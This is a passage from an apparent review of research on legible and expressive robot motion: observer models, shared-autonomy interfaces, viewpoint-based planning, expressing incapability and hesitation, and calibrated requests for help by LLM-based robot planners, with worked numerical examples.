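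People scored significantly higher in the game whenever they wore the wristband. The headset alone did not significantly reduce steering time compared with the panel or the wristband alone. Wearing both the headset and the wristband led to the shortest steering time and the most efficient teaching. Some participants found the headset uncomfortable, and Mullen and colleagues suggest that a well-placed screen with a wristband might work about as well.

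Legible motion has the same weakness as the headset, because the user cannot see which goal the robot has inferred when she looks away from the arm, and the motion cannot regain her attention. Liu and colleagues compared legible motion only with ordinary assistance, so their results do not show whether it works better than a screen or a headset, or whether adding a wristband would help.

### When the user can see the robot's belief

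People act differently once they can see what the robot has inferred, so software that doesn't account for this change may misinterpret their actions. In *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy*, Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues (2024) showed people the robot's belief about their goal as percentages on a screen. Both the 25 online participants and the 10 who steered a real robot arm gave fewer commands when they could see the percentages. The researchers conclude that people give up control more readily when the robot is right and intervene more readily when it is wrong. Their statistical tests support the overall drop in commands, but they did not separately test the increase in interventions.

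They built this conclusion into the model of the user. In the ordinary model, every push costs her effort. In the new one, the software multiplies that effort by its current belief in each goal, so that

cost of a push for goal G = effort · b(G) − progress toward G

If the robot already gives the right goal a probability near 1, the person has little reason to push. A push is therefore evidence that the goal on the screen is wrong.

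Suppose the robot's belief is 0.8 for a fork and 0.2 for a spoon, and she pushes toward both equally. Effort, progress and k are all 1. The ordinary model would leave the belief unchanged because the push fits both goals equally well. In the new model, the push has a cost of −0.2 if she wants the fork and −0.8 if she wants the spoon, so the belief in the fork drops to 0.69.

This works only if she has seen the percentages and responds to them. If she keeps steering toward the fork out of habit, and the spoon is in nearly the same direction, her pushes will make the robot less sure of a correct inference. This could easily happen if she is watching the arm instead of the screen.

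In a second experiment, 12 people did three kitchen tasks with the old model, the old model plus the percentages, and the new model plus the percentages. They gave significantly fewer commands with the new model in all three tasks, and felt that the robot predicted their goals better and was easier to control. Hoegerman and colleagues also had the robot gradually increase its share of control whenever the user let go, so some of the benefit may have come from this. A gradual takeover also gives the user a moment to notice a mistake, unlike Liu and colleagues' immediate takeover.

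These arms choose from a fixed list of possible goals. If the user wants something that is not on the list, such as a napkin the camera has missed, the percentages for the other objects still add up to 100. The display might then show 95 percent for the fork, and an arm that moved legibly would clearly head for it. The user could tell from either that the robot had inferred the wrong goal, but not that the napkin was not on its list.

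## When the robot misjudges its observer

A robot's attempt to be legible can also fail if it leaves out a goal that the observer considers possible. Suppose that in the two-cup example the observer sees a third cup at (3, 4), farther to the right. The robot has left this cup out of its calculation because the arm cannot reach it, but she doesn't know it is out of reach. When the hand swings out through (1, 1), the robot predicts that her belief in the right cup will reach 0.95. If she considers all three cups equally likely at the start, she gives the right cup 0.20 and the third cup 0.79. A straight reach would have been shorter and left her belief in the right cup at 0.49.

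The list of goals is one of five things the standard observer model takes for granted:

| The model assumes that the observer | If this is false |
|---|---|
| expects the robot to minimize C | She judges the motion by another standard, like the viewers who expected HERB to swing its bulky hand out |
| has the same goals in mind as the robot | Moving away from one object can suggest another |
| sees the whole motion in three dimensions | The robot may exaggerate in a direction she can hardly see, or behind an obstacle |
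| watches all the time | She misses the early part, where the detour reveals most |
| reasons by Bayes' rule and exp(−k·C) | She overlooks differences that the formula counts, or uses cues that it leaves out |

If the observer isn't paying attention, the robot's detour is usually useless rather than misleading. If the observer looks up when a straight reach for the right cup is three quarters complete, the model already assigns that cup a probability of 0.99, so an earlier detour would not have helped.

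### Planning for a point of view

Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, call the observer in earlier planners "omniscient" because she is assumed to know the arm's exact position at every moment. A person in a wheelchair with an arm mounted beside her sees it from one side, so she has trouble noticing when it swings toward or away from her.

Their planner projects the trajectory and the goals onto a flat image, as a camera at her position would. If T is this projection, the cost that she perceives is

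C_view(ξ) = C(T(ξ))

The planner uses this cost in the usual belief formula and improves the trajectory by gradient ascent. The actual cost of the real motion must still stay within a limit.

In the two-cup example, suppose she sits to the left of the table and looks down at an angle of 30 degrees. The right cup is farther from her and therefore appears higher in her view. With k = 5, and ignoring perspective, her belief in the right cup when the hand is one unit forward would be:

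| Position of the hand | Seen from above | Seen from the left |
|---|---|---|
| On the straight path, at (0.25, 1) | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Out to the right, at (1, 1) | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 units above the straight path | 0.69 | 0.76 |

The two detours are almost equally long, but raising the hand works better for an observer on the left because, to her, the hand seems to move toward the farther cup. If her eyes were level with the table, the cups would line up and no motion could show which one the robot was reaching for.

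Nikolaidis and colleagues also model objects that hide part of the motion. While the robot's hand is out of sight, the modeled observer estimates where it could be from how much time has passed. The hand's actual path behind the object cannot affect her belief, so the legibility gradient there is zero. The planner therefore exaggerates the visible part of the motion and moves the hand nearly straight behind the object.

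Online tests of these ideas used trajectories of equal duration and cost. In one test with 94 people, the planner steered a dot past a small window in the object hiding it, which made the dot's goal significantly clearer (p = .010). In another, 196 people saw a dot from the side, and the viewpoint-based path was also more legible (p = .040). But scores for both paths fell near the end, when the dot moved down toward its target and several viewers thought it was changing goals. They had mistaken height for distance, so the descent looked like a return toward the nearer object.

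In a test with a simulated robot arm, 278 people named the right goal 44 percent of the time with viewpoint-based motion and 20 percent of the time with ordinary legible motion. The article's illustrations show two bottles. If the test also had two, guessing would have been right half the time, which would mean that both kinds of motion misled people, though the viewpoint-based motion did so less. Nikolaidis and colleagues conclude that changing the arm's motion may not be enough from some viewpoints, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well.

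### Crowded tables

Schmidt-Wolf, Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Clutter*, tested legible motion in person with 40 people and two Baxter robots, which are two-armed humanoids. One table had five objects in a row and the other had 20 bunched together. To measure clutter, the researchers fitted a bell curve to the objects' positions and calculated its divergence D from an even spread. The score exp(−D) was 1.0 for the tidy table and 0.06 for the cluttered one.

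The robot stopped partway through each reach, participants ranked their guesses about its target, and the researchers measured how far the guessed object was from the right one. They compared two planners. *A flexible optimization-based method for synthesizing intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2018) describes the first, which keeps the hand high until it is over the target and then lowers it. The new planner uses a potential field, in which the target attracts the hand and every other object repels it.

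Guesses were significantly farther off on the cluttered table with both planners (p < .0001). The planners did about equally well on the tidy table, but on the cluttered one the potential field led to better guesses, both early in the reach (p < .0001) and later (p < .05). A test on the tidy table alone would have missed this difference between the planners. The number of objects and their bunching changed together, so the experiment cannot show which one made the task harder.

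When asked what would help, participants mostly wanted smoother motion than the potential field produced, and many recommended straight lines. Neither planner moved the hand in a straight line, so the study did not test this advice.

In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues had thirty people face a real Baxter robot across a row of 15 cups and turn a pointer toward the cup they thought the arm was reaching for. Each person watched 50 recorded reaches three times, in random order. Every reach took eight seconds, and the researchers measured when the pointer settled on the right cup.

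On average, people settled on a guess soonest when the robot's hand moved in a straight line while pointing at the cup. They were second fastest when the pointing hand followed an exaggerated curve, and generally slowest when the robot took the path with the least joint movement. Zhao and colleagues conclude that straight motion is more legible than curved motion among many objects, but the difference between the two was not significant in any of their nine comparisons. The data show only that the curve brought no detectable benefit.

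The observer model can explain this, because most cups in a row have neighbors on both sides and, as in the three-cup example, a swing away from one neighbor suggests the other. Another of their results is harder to explain with the model. When the hand followed the same straight path but pointed down instead of at the cup, people took significantly longer to settle on the right cup. A cost based only on the hand's position would be the same for both motions.

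### What people do to make themselves clear

Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018), in *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, asked whether people exaggerate their movements at all when they want to be understood. Fourteen participants reached for one of two bottles 5 centimeters apart. In half the trials, the experimenter across the table worked on a laptop. In the others, the experimenter watched, and participants tried to make their choice clear through motion alone.

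When someone was watching, the average reach took 750 milliseconds instead of 650, and the hand opened fully after 59 percent of the motion instead of 71 percent. People also often changed their grasp, for example taking the bottle from the top instead of the side. They rarely took a visible detour, except when one bottle partly blocked the other. The video could not have shown very small detours, and an earlier study had measured deviations of up to 1.6 centimeters. Two people in the pilot test exaggerated strongly, but they already knew the research on legible robots.

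Kebüde and colleagues then gave these cues to a simulated arm and showed 30 people 96 videos. Participants stopped each video when they thought they knew the target. Their score was the fraction of the video they had watched, or 1 if they guessed wrong, so lower was better:

| Cues in the arm's motion | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.533 |
| Exaggeration | 0.629 |
| Slower motion and a changed grasp | 0.460 |
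| All four: exaggeration, slower motion, changed grasp, early hand opening | 0.444 |

Exaggeration alone made guesses significantly worse. Kebüde and colleagues suspect that the viewpoint and poor depth perception partly caused this, because the arm always swung sideways and people saw it on a flat screen, shown from across the table. The score may also favor slow motion, since someone who decides after the same number of seconds has watched a smaller fraction of a longer video.

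The earlier experiments in which exaggeration helped still stand, but these results limit where we can expect it to work. In *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion*, Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) compared several ways of generating motion and found that their relative performance depended on the arm's design and the measure of success.

### Showing what a robot values

A passenger in a self-driving car may want to know how the car weighs safety against speed. Depending on that balance, it might cut in front of another car or brake and merge behind it. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) studied how a robot can reveal such priorities through a few well-chosen examples.

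Their simulated car maximizes a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from other cars and how sharply it accelerates. The weights are θ. A modeled observer starts with a belief over possible weights and updates it after each example:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) · P(example 1 | θ) · P(example 2 | θ) · …

From 21,216 traffic situations, the software repeatedly picks the one in which the car's best behavior would most increase the observer's belief in the true weights. An empty road is a poor choice because cautious and aggressive cars drive the same way on it.

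Huang and colleagues compared different forms of P(example | θ). An exact observer rules out any weights θ for which the example is not optimal. An approximate observer considers the distance d between the example and the best trajectory for those weights. This observer either rules out the weights when d is above a threshold or reduces their probability according to exp(−λ·d), where λ sets how strongly distance counts. The researchers measured d as the difference in reward, as the physical distance between the trajectories, or by whether both trajectories followed the same strategy, such as merging in front. Using the difference in reward as d in exp(−λ·d) gives the noisily rational formula of the standard observer model.

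The software chose a single example for the exact observer. Every other set of weights would have produced a slightly different trajectory in that situation, so one example ruled them all out. Real people can't spot such small differences. In the user study, 161 people watched examples chosen for one of these observers and then tried to recognize the car's driving in six new situations, choosing from four trajectories in each.

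Examples chosen for an observer who rules out weights by physical distance taught people the most, significantly more than the example chosen for an exact observer (p = .025). The researchers selected this model as the best after seeing the scores, so the p-value probably overstates the evidence. Most of the other approximate models were hardly better than the exact one. Models based on reward did worst on average, although the difference between the three distance measures was not quite significant (p = .07). Reward-based models may have done worse because people judge whether two trajectories look alike, not whether they earn similar rewards.

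Even the best examples were not significantly better than eight situations chosen at random (p = .23). Participants who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to assume that it would always merge in front. They did worse on merges behind a car than people who had seen neither kind. When the software also included each strategy, its examples were better than the random ones, though the difference was barely significant (p = .049).

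### Changing the model or the observer

One remedy is to learn the observer's cost function from human demonstrations. Dragan and Srinivasa point out that beginners struggle to give good demonstrations, and that learning from demonstrations becomes computationally intractable for robots with many joints. The diffusion models of Shi et al. and Jacquet Crétides et al. learn from example motions, but neither adapts to the person watching.

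The opposite approach is to teach people how the robot moves. In Dragan and Srinivasa's familiarization study, 25 people watched 13 videos of HERB reaching for a bottle in different places. Before and after, they tried to pick HERB's real motion from three options. Their accuracy rose from 62 to 77 percent, but not for bottle positions at the edge of the table that the videos had not shown. With a less natural motion, which used the shoulder more and the wrist less, accuracy rose from 34 to only 48 percent. Showing 21 or 29 videos instead of 13 did not help.

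Familiarity can also make people too trusting. Sixteen people stood as close to the real robot as they felt was safe. After watching the videos, they stood about 19 centimeters closer, and half of them were then too close to be safe. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might therefore sometimes be safer.

People might learn more from better examples than from more examples. *Learning about Robot Motions with Variation Theory* (2023) interprets familiarization as partly repetition and argues that people also need contrasting examples, including examples of what the robot would not do. This fits the driving study, in which people misunderstood the car after seeing only one of its strategies.

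A robot can also estimate what a person currently believes about its goal from how she responds. Suppose the arm has clearly moved toward the tissue, and the robot's model of the woman at the joystick gives an 80 percent chance that she lets go if she has understood the goal, but only a 20 percent chance if she has not. If she keeps steering, the estimated chance that she has understood falls from 50 to 20 percent, and the robot could signal again or show its goal on a screen. The model could be wrong, however, since she may understand the goal and keep steering because she likes to.

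Goyal and colleagues tested a simpler form of adaptation in a hallway. When the robot signaled a fixed passing side, pedestrians walked more smoothly than with ordinary robot motion, but some found the robot rigid or unresponsive. A robot that updated its choice of side as pedestrians moved gave more consistent benefits, including better ratings. Spoken or written messages can also adapt to what a person still needs to know. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), a robot told people the most informative steps of its plan first, and after a fifth of the plan they identified its goal 85 percent of the time.

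If the robot cannot tell which observer model is right, it can choose a motion that works reasonably well under several. Huang and colleagues tested each set of examples on all their modeled observers, and the sets chosen by physical distance worked well for most of them. The same distance measure also did best with real people. In the two-cup example, the hand could move out and up, passing 0.5 units above (0.7, 1). An observer above would then give the right cup a probability of 0.90, and an observer on the left would give it 0.78. This path is slightly shorter than either detour in the table. But this approach protects only against the possibilities the designer has thought of. An observer above who also had the third cup in mind would still consider that cup the most likely target, with a probability of 0.61.

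## Expressing uncertainty, hesitation and inability

Legible motion helps when a robot has settled on a goal, is free to pursue it and can achieve it. Suppose a robot's arm stops beside a cup. The robot may not know whether the person wants the cup or the tissue next to it, in which case she should name the one she wants. It may be unsure whether to go first because she is also reaching for the cup, in which case she should take it or pull back. Or the cup may be too heavy for the robot, and she should lift it herself. The stationary arm looks the same in all three cases, so she can't tell which response is needed. Pagliarani and colleagues add that hesitation can also reflect caution or replanning.

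### Showing what the robot cannot do

*Expressing Robot Incapability* (Kwon, Huang and Dragan, 2018) presents a way for a robot to show both what it is trying to do and why it can't. The robot looks for the motion most similar to a successful attempt among those it can still make. If a cup is too heavy, the robot keeps its hand on the cup and raises its elbow, as if straining to lift it.

The planner minimizes

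c(ξ) + (1/λ) · Σ ‖ξ(t+1) − ξ(t)‖²

while keeping the hand at the point where it got stuck and avoiding collisions. The sum keeps the motion smooth, λ sets how much smoothness counts, and c measures how little the attempt resembles success. Kwon and colleagues compared three versions of c:

| What the attempt imitates | Lifting a heavy cup | Pushing a shelf that won't move |
|---|---|---|
| The joint angles of a successful attempt | Elbow moves down | Robot backs away, as if pulling |
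| The movement of each part of the arm | Elbow rises | Arm swings to the left |
| The movement of the hand, using the elbow, shoulder and base | Elbow rises | Robot moves toward the shelf |

Only the last version worked for both tasks. It also needs a measure of similarity between v₁, the movement of a body part, and v₂, the movement the hand would have made. Squared distance produced a push that was barely visible. The dot product rewards large movements, and it made the elbow twist sideways during the lift. Kwon and colleagues therefore used

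similarity = ‖v₁‖ · ‖v₂‖ · (cos θ)^k

where θ is the angle between the two movements and a higher k makes direction matter more. (This k is unrelated to the rationality coefficient.) Suppose the hand should have risen 10 centimeters, and the elbow can move either 3 centimeters straight up or 8 centimeters at 60 degrees to the vertical. With k = 1, which is the dot product, these score 30 and 40. With k = 3, they score 30 and 10, so the robot raises its elbow straight up. The exponent has to be odd, because an even one would reward movement in exactly the wrong direction.

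In the main study, 120 people watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks: lifting a cup, opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle, or pushing an immovable object forward or sideways. Half saw the optimized attempts. The others saw the robot repeatedly draw back and return to the point of failure. Of those who saw the optimized attempts, 95 percent picked the right goal from four options, compared with 60 percent of the others. The optimized attempts helped most with the pushing tasks, since reaching for a cup already suggests lifting it.

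On average, people ranked the correct cause of failure 1.98 out of five, improved from 3.02. The options included both "too heavy" and "not strong enough", which look the same in the motion, so someone who understood the motion could still have ranked the correct cause second. People were also more willing to help the robot that made the attempts.

In all five tasks, the robot's hand was already at an object that would not move. Kwon and colleagues note that their method cannot express a failure to grasp or perceive something. Computing an attempt took about half a second when the robot's base stayed still, so a robot could compute one when it discovers the problem.

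### Negotiating who goes first

Two people reaching for the same object often make jerky, hesitant movements while each decides whether to give way. In *Did you see it hesitate?*, Moon, Parker and colleagues (2011) recorded people's reaches with and without hesitation and replayed them on a robot arm. The 86 people who scored the recordings could recognize hesitation in the robot's motion as well as in the human's.

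In *What should a robot do?*, Moon (2012) turned the recordings into an acceleration profile, a pattern of speeding up and slowing down that a robot can follow when someone reaches into its path. People recognized the result as hesitation both in videos and when they worked with the robot. But they did not rate the robot significantly better than one that avoided collisions abruptly, as industrial robots typically do, and team performance did not differ significantly either.

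Moon's later thesis, *Negotiating with robots*, describes a robot that adjusts its hesitation in real time to what the person does, so that the two can negotiate. This negotiation resolved conflicts faster and significantly improved the outcome of the shared task. Moon, Hashmi and colleagues (2021) also reported positive results when they compared it with a robot that just stopped. The benefit therefore seems to come more from the exchange than from looking hesitant.

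People can also give way too often to a robot that negotiates. In an interview, *The Cobot Experience* (2020), Moon said that people tend to yield to a very persistent robot. Designers can tune how readily the robot yields, but Moon had not yet studied the effects of doing so. Some of the time saved may come from people giving up their turn, which is a doubtful benefit in a robot meant to assist them.

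### What an unsure arm looks like

Bector, Yeoh and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Uncertainty*, split the motion of a robot's hand into two parts: movement toward or away from an object, and movement around it. An approach followed by a retreat suggests a conflict over whether to proceed, while movement around the object suggests that the robot is gathering information. They showed 55 people four animations of an arm approaching an object:

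| Intended impression | Main features of the motion | People who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Direct approach, one pause | 47 |
| Curious | Approach with sideways looks, two pauses | 29 |
| Hesitant | Five pauses, three slow retreats | 34 |
| Fearful | Four pauses, an abrupt retreat, a shiver | 38 |

Participants saw all four animations together and chose from a list containing all four answers, so they could get some right by elimination. Even if that raises the chance of a correct guess to one in four, all the results are well above it. Retreats were an especially strong cue. When Bector and colleagues compared five retreats with one, 54 people found the version with five more hesitant and one disagreed.

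However, the impressions overlapped. Thirteen people thought the curious arm was hesitant, and 14 thought the hesitant arm was fearful. There was also only one object, so the study can't show whether viewers would know what the robot was unsure about. According to *Dance2Hesitate* (2026), people hesitate for several reasons, such as to negotiate the right of way, communicate uncertainty or soften a commitment. Hesitation in speech can also be ambiguous. In experiments described in *to errr is robot*, listeners were more likely to interpret a robot's answer as a rejection if it was hesitant than if it was fluent.

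### Keeping both goals open

A robot that doesn't know which object a person wants can start with movement that is useful for either. In the two-cup example, the hand can move up the middle, along the line from (0, 0) to (0, 4), until the person makes her choice clear. The alternative is to head straight for the right cup and turn back if she wants the left one. The extra distance depends on when the robot finds out:

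| Hand's distance forward when she makes her choice clear | Up the middle | Toward the right cup, if she wants the left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 2.00 |

Heading straight for the right cup adds no distance if she wants that cup. If she makes her choice clear when the hand is two units forward, the middle path is shorter on average whenever the left cup has a probability above about 26 percent. The middle path also causes much less delay than waiting. If the hand moves one unit per second and she takes two seconds to decide, the middle path adds 0.11 seconds, while stopping at the start adds two seconds.

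But she can't tell from this motion that the robot needs anything from her. She may think it has already chosen a cup or, if there is an object in the middle, that it is reaching for that object. Slowing down gives her more time to respond, and stopping keeps the hand from getting in her way, but she can't tell from either what the robot needs to know.

A robot's motion can work as a question if the person already knows how to answer it. In *Timely Negotiation and Correction of Shared Intentions With Body Motion* (2019), a robot could hand an object to a person's left or right hand. The person answered by extending one hand, or both if either would do. The robot could hesitate, change its choice partway, or abandon the handover if the person walked away.

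### When a question is worth the interruption

A robot should ask when the expected gain from the answer exceeds the cost of the interruption. The gain is the difference between how well the robot expects to do with the answer and without it. If there are two possible goals and a reliable answer, the rule is

ask if (1 − b) · L > c

where b is the robot's belief in the likelier goal, L is the loss from pursuing the wrong one, and c is the cost of asking.

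Suppose fetching the wrong object wastes 20 seconds and a question takes 4 seconds of the person's time. If the robot is 70% sure which object the person wants, the answer saves 0.3 × 20 = 6 seconds on average, so the robot should ask. At 90%, it saves only 2 seconds, so the robot should act without asking. The two options are equal at 80%. If the wrong choice could spill hot tea, and the person considers that as bad as losing 400 seconds, the robot should ask unless it is at least 99% sure.

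Answers can also be wrong. If she misunderstands the question one time in ten, asking at a belief of 0.7 reduces the chance of a mistake from 30 to 10 percent. This saves 4 seconds on average, the same time it takes to ask the question. At a belief of 0.9, asking would save no time, because the robot is already as likely to be right as she is.

The robot should also consider what it would learn without asking. If the user's next push on the joystick is likely to show which of two goals she wants, the robot can keep considering both for another second instead of asking. Mullen and colleagues timed their wristband alerts in a similar way.

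### Questions that people can answer and learn from

A request for help is only useful if it is legible, meaning that the listener can tell what to do. *Asking for Help Using Inverse Semantics* (Tellex et al., 2014) applies this idea to robots that assemble furniture. The robot uses a model of how people understand language to search for words that would lead a listener to the action it needs.

Suppose a robot needs a specific one of two white table legs, and there is also a black one. If the robot says "Help me", the listener has to guess what is wrong. If it says "Hand me the white leg", she has a one-in-two chance of choosing correctly. "Hand me the white leg next to the box" identifies the right leg, provided she can see the box.

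A robot's questions also reveal what it knows, as with the robot that had learned to grasp a chair leg but not where to put it. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2021), in *Here's What I've Learned*, used this idea to develop a method for choosing questions. In their example, a robot knows that it should stack dishes but not how high to carry them, so it shows a person two motions and asks which is better. If one motion carries the dishes low and stacks them, and the other carries them high and puts them elsewhere, the answer helps the robot learn the right height. But the person may conclude that the robot doesn't know it should stack them.

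Their model of the person assumes that she expects the motions in a question to resemble what the robot has learned:

P(question | what the robot has learned) ∝ exp(−‖(μ_Q, σ_Q) − (μ, σ)‖²)

Here μ and σ are the average and spread of features such as height in the behavior the robot has learned, and μ_Q and σ_Q are the average and spread of the same features in the question's motions. Suppose the robot has learned an average distance from the stack of 0, with no spread, and an average height of 0.5, with a spread of 0.3. If both motions in a question stack the dishes, one at a height of 0.2 and the other at 0.8, the question matches the learned behavior exactly and the exponential is 1. If one motion instead leaves the dishes at a distance of 1 from the stack, the exponential falls to 0.61.

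The robot chooses the question with the highest value of

information gained + λ · person's belief in what the robot has really learned

where λ sets how much revealing counts. As the robot learns, answers have less to add, so its questions gradually become demonstrations of what it knows.

In an online survey by Habibian and colleagues, 50 people saw questions chosen only to reveal what the robot had learned, and they correctly judged which preferences it was unsure about. In simulations, questions chosen only to inform the robot revealed no more about its learning than random questions did. The simulated people followed the same model that the robot used to choose its questions, which favors the method. The team also ran in-person studies and concluded that questions chosen for both purposes let the robot learn as quickly as the standard approach while keeping people informed.

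### Calibrating a robot's requests for help

The rule for asking depends on b being accurate. If the software reports 90 percent confidence but is right only 70 percent of the time, it will skip a question that would have saved 6 seconds. This is a particular risk for robots that plan with large language models, which can be confident even when they are wrong.

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) addresses uncertainty with a system called KnowNo. Suppose someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, but the counter has both a plastic bowl and a metal one. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the software uses the probability of each answer as a confidence score.

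KnowNo uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold for these scores from past cases with known answers. For each of N such cases, it computes 1 minus the score the model gave the correct option. It sorts these numbers from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, where ε is the acceptable failure rate. If this number is q, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 1 − q. It acts if exactly one option remains, and otherwise asks for help.

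Suppose there are nine past cases, with values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. For ε = 0.2, the software takes the eighth value, 0.70, and subtracts it from 1 to get a threshold of 0.30. If the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.35, both exceed the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If they score 0.75 and 0.15, only the plastic bowl exceeds it, so the robot uses that bowl without asking. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter calculation to allow for an unlucky sample.

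If new situations come from the same distribution as the past cases and people answer correctly, the robot succeeds at least 1 − ε of the time. This holds even if the model's scores are poor, but the robot then asks for help more often. For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest score in each sequence. It needed 10 to 24 percent less help than the methods Ren and colleagues compared it with.

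The guarantee is an average over all tasks and counts every failure equally. Putting a metal bowl in the microwave counts the same as putting in the wrong plastic bowl, whereas the rule with L and c would make the robot more careful about the metal one. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) recommends calibrating decisions separately when their failures differ in severity. It also notes that the statistical assumption behind KnowNo is less plausible for tasks with several steps.

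Most of KnowNo's successors try to reduce unnecessary questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model further so that fewer options pass the threshold, while the calibration still provides the guarantee. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) first has the model list what the person might mean, such as inserting a block into the left or the right hole, and assign each meaning a probability. This made the scores more accurate before calibration and reduced requests for help.

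*Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) checks for ambiguity separately from the model's confidence in its plan. If someone asks for "something to drink" and there are a cola, a lemonade and an apple, the request is ambiguous because two items fit, even if the model is confident about one of them. The distinction matters because the person can resolve an ambiguous request by choosing a drink but may not be able to help with a faulty plan.

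A robot can also consult a larger model before it interrupts anyone. In *DROM* (2026), a small, fast model handles a request when exactly one of the robot's skills passes a threshold, and a large language model interprets all other requests. In a test with 750 requests, 520 went to the large model.

### Looking decided or looking unsure

An exaggerated reach can make a robot look surer than it is. Suppose the robot believes with a probability of 0.7 that the person wants the right-hand cup. If its hand swings out through (1, 1), the modeled observer gives a probability of 0.95 that the robot is reaching for that cup. This is compatible with the robot's 0.7, which is about what the person wants. But most people in Bector and colleagues' study thought an arm that moved directly was confident, so the person may well take a clear reach as a sign that the robot is sure.

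Showing doubt through motion can hide the robot's goal. When the robot reaches straight for the right cup, the observer's belief that this cup is the goal is 0.69 after the hand has moved one unit forward and 0.90 after two. If the hand then retreats by one unit to look hesitant, her belief falls back to 0.69, because in this model it depends only on where the hand is.

The robot can avoid this by moving toward its best guess and asking a question to show its doubt. It could reach halfway toward the right-hand cup, pause and ask, "This one?" By then she can tell which cup it means, and a wrong guess adds only 0.44 units to the path. If the robot's belief in its guess is 0.7, the expected detour is 0.13 units, compared with 0.60 if it waits until it reaches the cup to ask.

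## Animation principles and expressive motion

Film animators also have to show what a character is about to do and why, often without words. Frank Thomas and Ollie Johnston wrote down the Disney studio's principles for this in the early 1980s, and John Lasseter of Pixar later applied them to computer animation. Lasseter wanted every action to look like the result of a thought. A character should look at the cheese in a mousetrap for some time before snatching it, because this is a big decision.

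Hielscher, Scaparro and Arras (2026), in *Context-Aware Generation and Modulation of Expressive Motion Behavior using Multimodal Foundation Models*, express several of these principles as numbers that software can adjust. Each joint of the robot moves according to

τ² · ÿ = α · (β · (g − y) − τ · ẏ) + f

Here y is the joint's angle, and ẏ and ÿ are its speed and acceleration. The part in brackets acts like a damped spring that pulls the joint toward its final angle g, with α and β setting the stiffness. The term f is an extra push, learned from a recorded gesture, that gives the movement its shape. Each principle changes a different part of this system:

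| Principle | What changes | Example on a robot |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipation | The joint first accelerates the opposite way | A drone backs up before it flies forward |
| Exaggeration | A factor above 1 multiplies f | A robot gives a long-awaited visitor a bigger greeting |
| Slow in and slow out | The movement progresses more slowly at both ends | A mobile robot picks up speed gradually and brakes gradually |
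| Follow-through | One joint also moves in proportion to another, as if loosely attached | A marimba-playing robot follows through on its strokes |
| Timing | τ stretches or shortens the whole movement | A robot rolls away briskly after a success and slowly after a failure |

*Expressing Thought* (Takayama, Dooley and Ju, 2011) reports that Shimon, a marimba-playing robot, visibly raises its mallet before a note so that human musicians can play in time with it.

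Some animation principles work poorly on rigid robots. *Invisible Strings* (2026) notes that exaggerating motion and squashing and stretching the body, as cartoons do, require a very flexible robot unless designers adapt these principles. Legible motion planners achieve a kind of exaggeration with a rigid arm by bending its path.

### Forethought and reaction

Robots often stand still while they compute a plan and then move suddenly. Takayama and colleagues report that even robotics researchers have mistaken a planning robot for an idle one and narrowly avoided being hit. They made animated clips of the PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, opening a door, delivering a drink, showing someone into a room, or asking for help plugging itself in. In some clips it showed forethought, for instance by looking around the door handle and scratching its head. In some it also reacted to the outcome, raising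 its torso after a success and slumping after a failure.

The 273 online viewers each saw the robot with or without forethought, and with or without reactions. They described what it was trying to do, rated their confidence in that description from 1 to 7, and rated the robot itself. Forethought raised average confidence from 5.20 to 5.69, and also raised ratings of the robot's appeal (4.27 to 4.83) and approachability (4.54 to 5.05). But it did not significantly increase the share of correct descriptions (p = .37).

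A description counted as correct if it contained one of two verbs, such as "open" or "enter" for the door, so this measure could have missed a real improvement. Correctness depended much more on the scene than on forethought, with 84 percent of descriptions correct for the door and 29 percent for showing someone into a room. In this study, forethought made people more certain but did not measurably increase how often they were right. This could cause harm with an assistive robot, since a person who is wrongly certain has less reason to watch it.

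Reactions raised the robot's combined rating for competence and intelligence from 3.86 to 4.72. Succeeding at the task instead of failing raised it about as much, from 3.86 to 4.74. The clips already showed whether the robot had succeeded, so the reaction improved viewers' opinion of the robot without having to give them new information.

### When anticipation helps

In *Anticipation in Robot Motion*, Gielniak and Thomaz made gestures clearer by showing the pose that conveys their meaning earlier. Their software groups the moments of a recorded gesture by which way the palm faces. It treats the largest group as that pose, such as the raised palm of a stop signal, and finds the shortest route to it through the recorded poses. When 224 people tried to name gestures from still images, 12 of the 13 gestures were easiest to recognize from this pose.

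Another 82 people watched videos of the humanoid robot Simon and stopped each one when they could name the gesture. On average, they correctly named the altered gestures, which showed the identifying pose earlier, 697 milliseconds sooner. In a further experiment, 210 people saw videos that ended at different points. The altered gestures were easier to name only if the video ended between 40 and 100 percent of the way to the identifying pose. Shorter videos showed too little of the gesture, and by the end of longer ones both versions had shown the pose. The method depends on gestures that people already know, and a reach for one of two cups has no identifying pose to show earlier.

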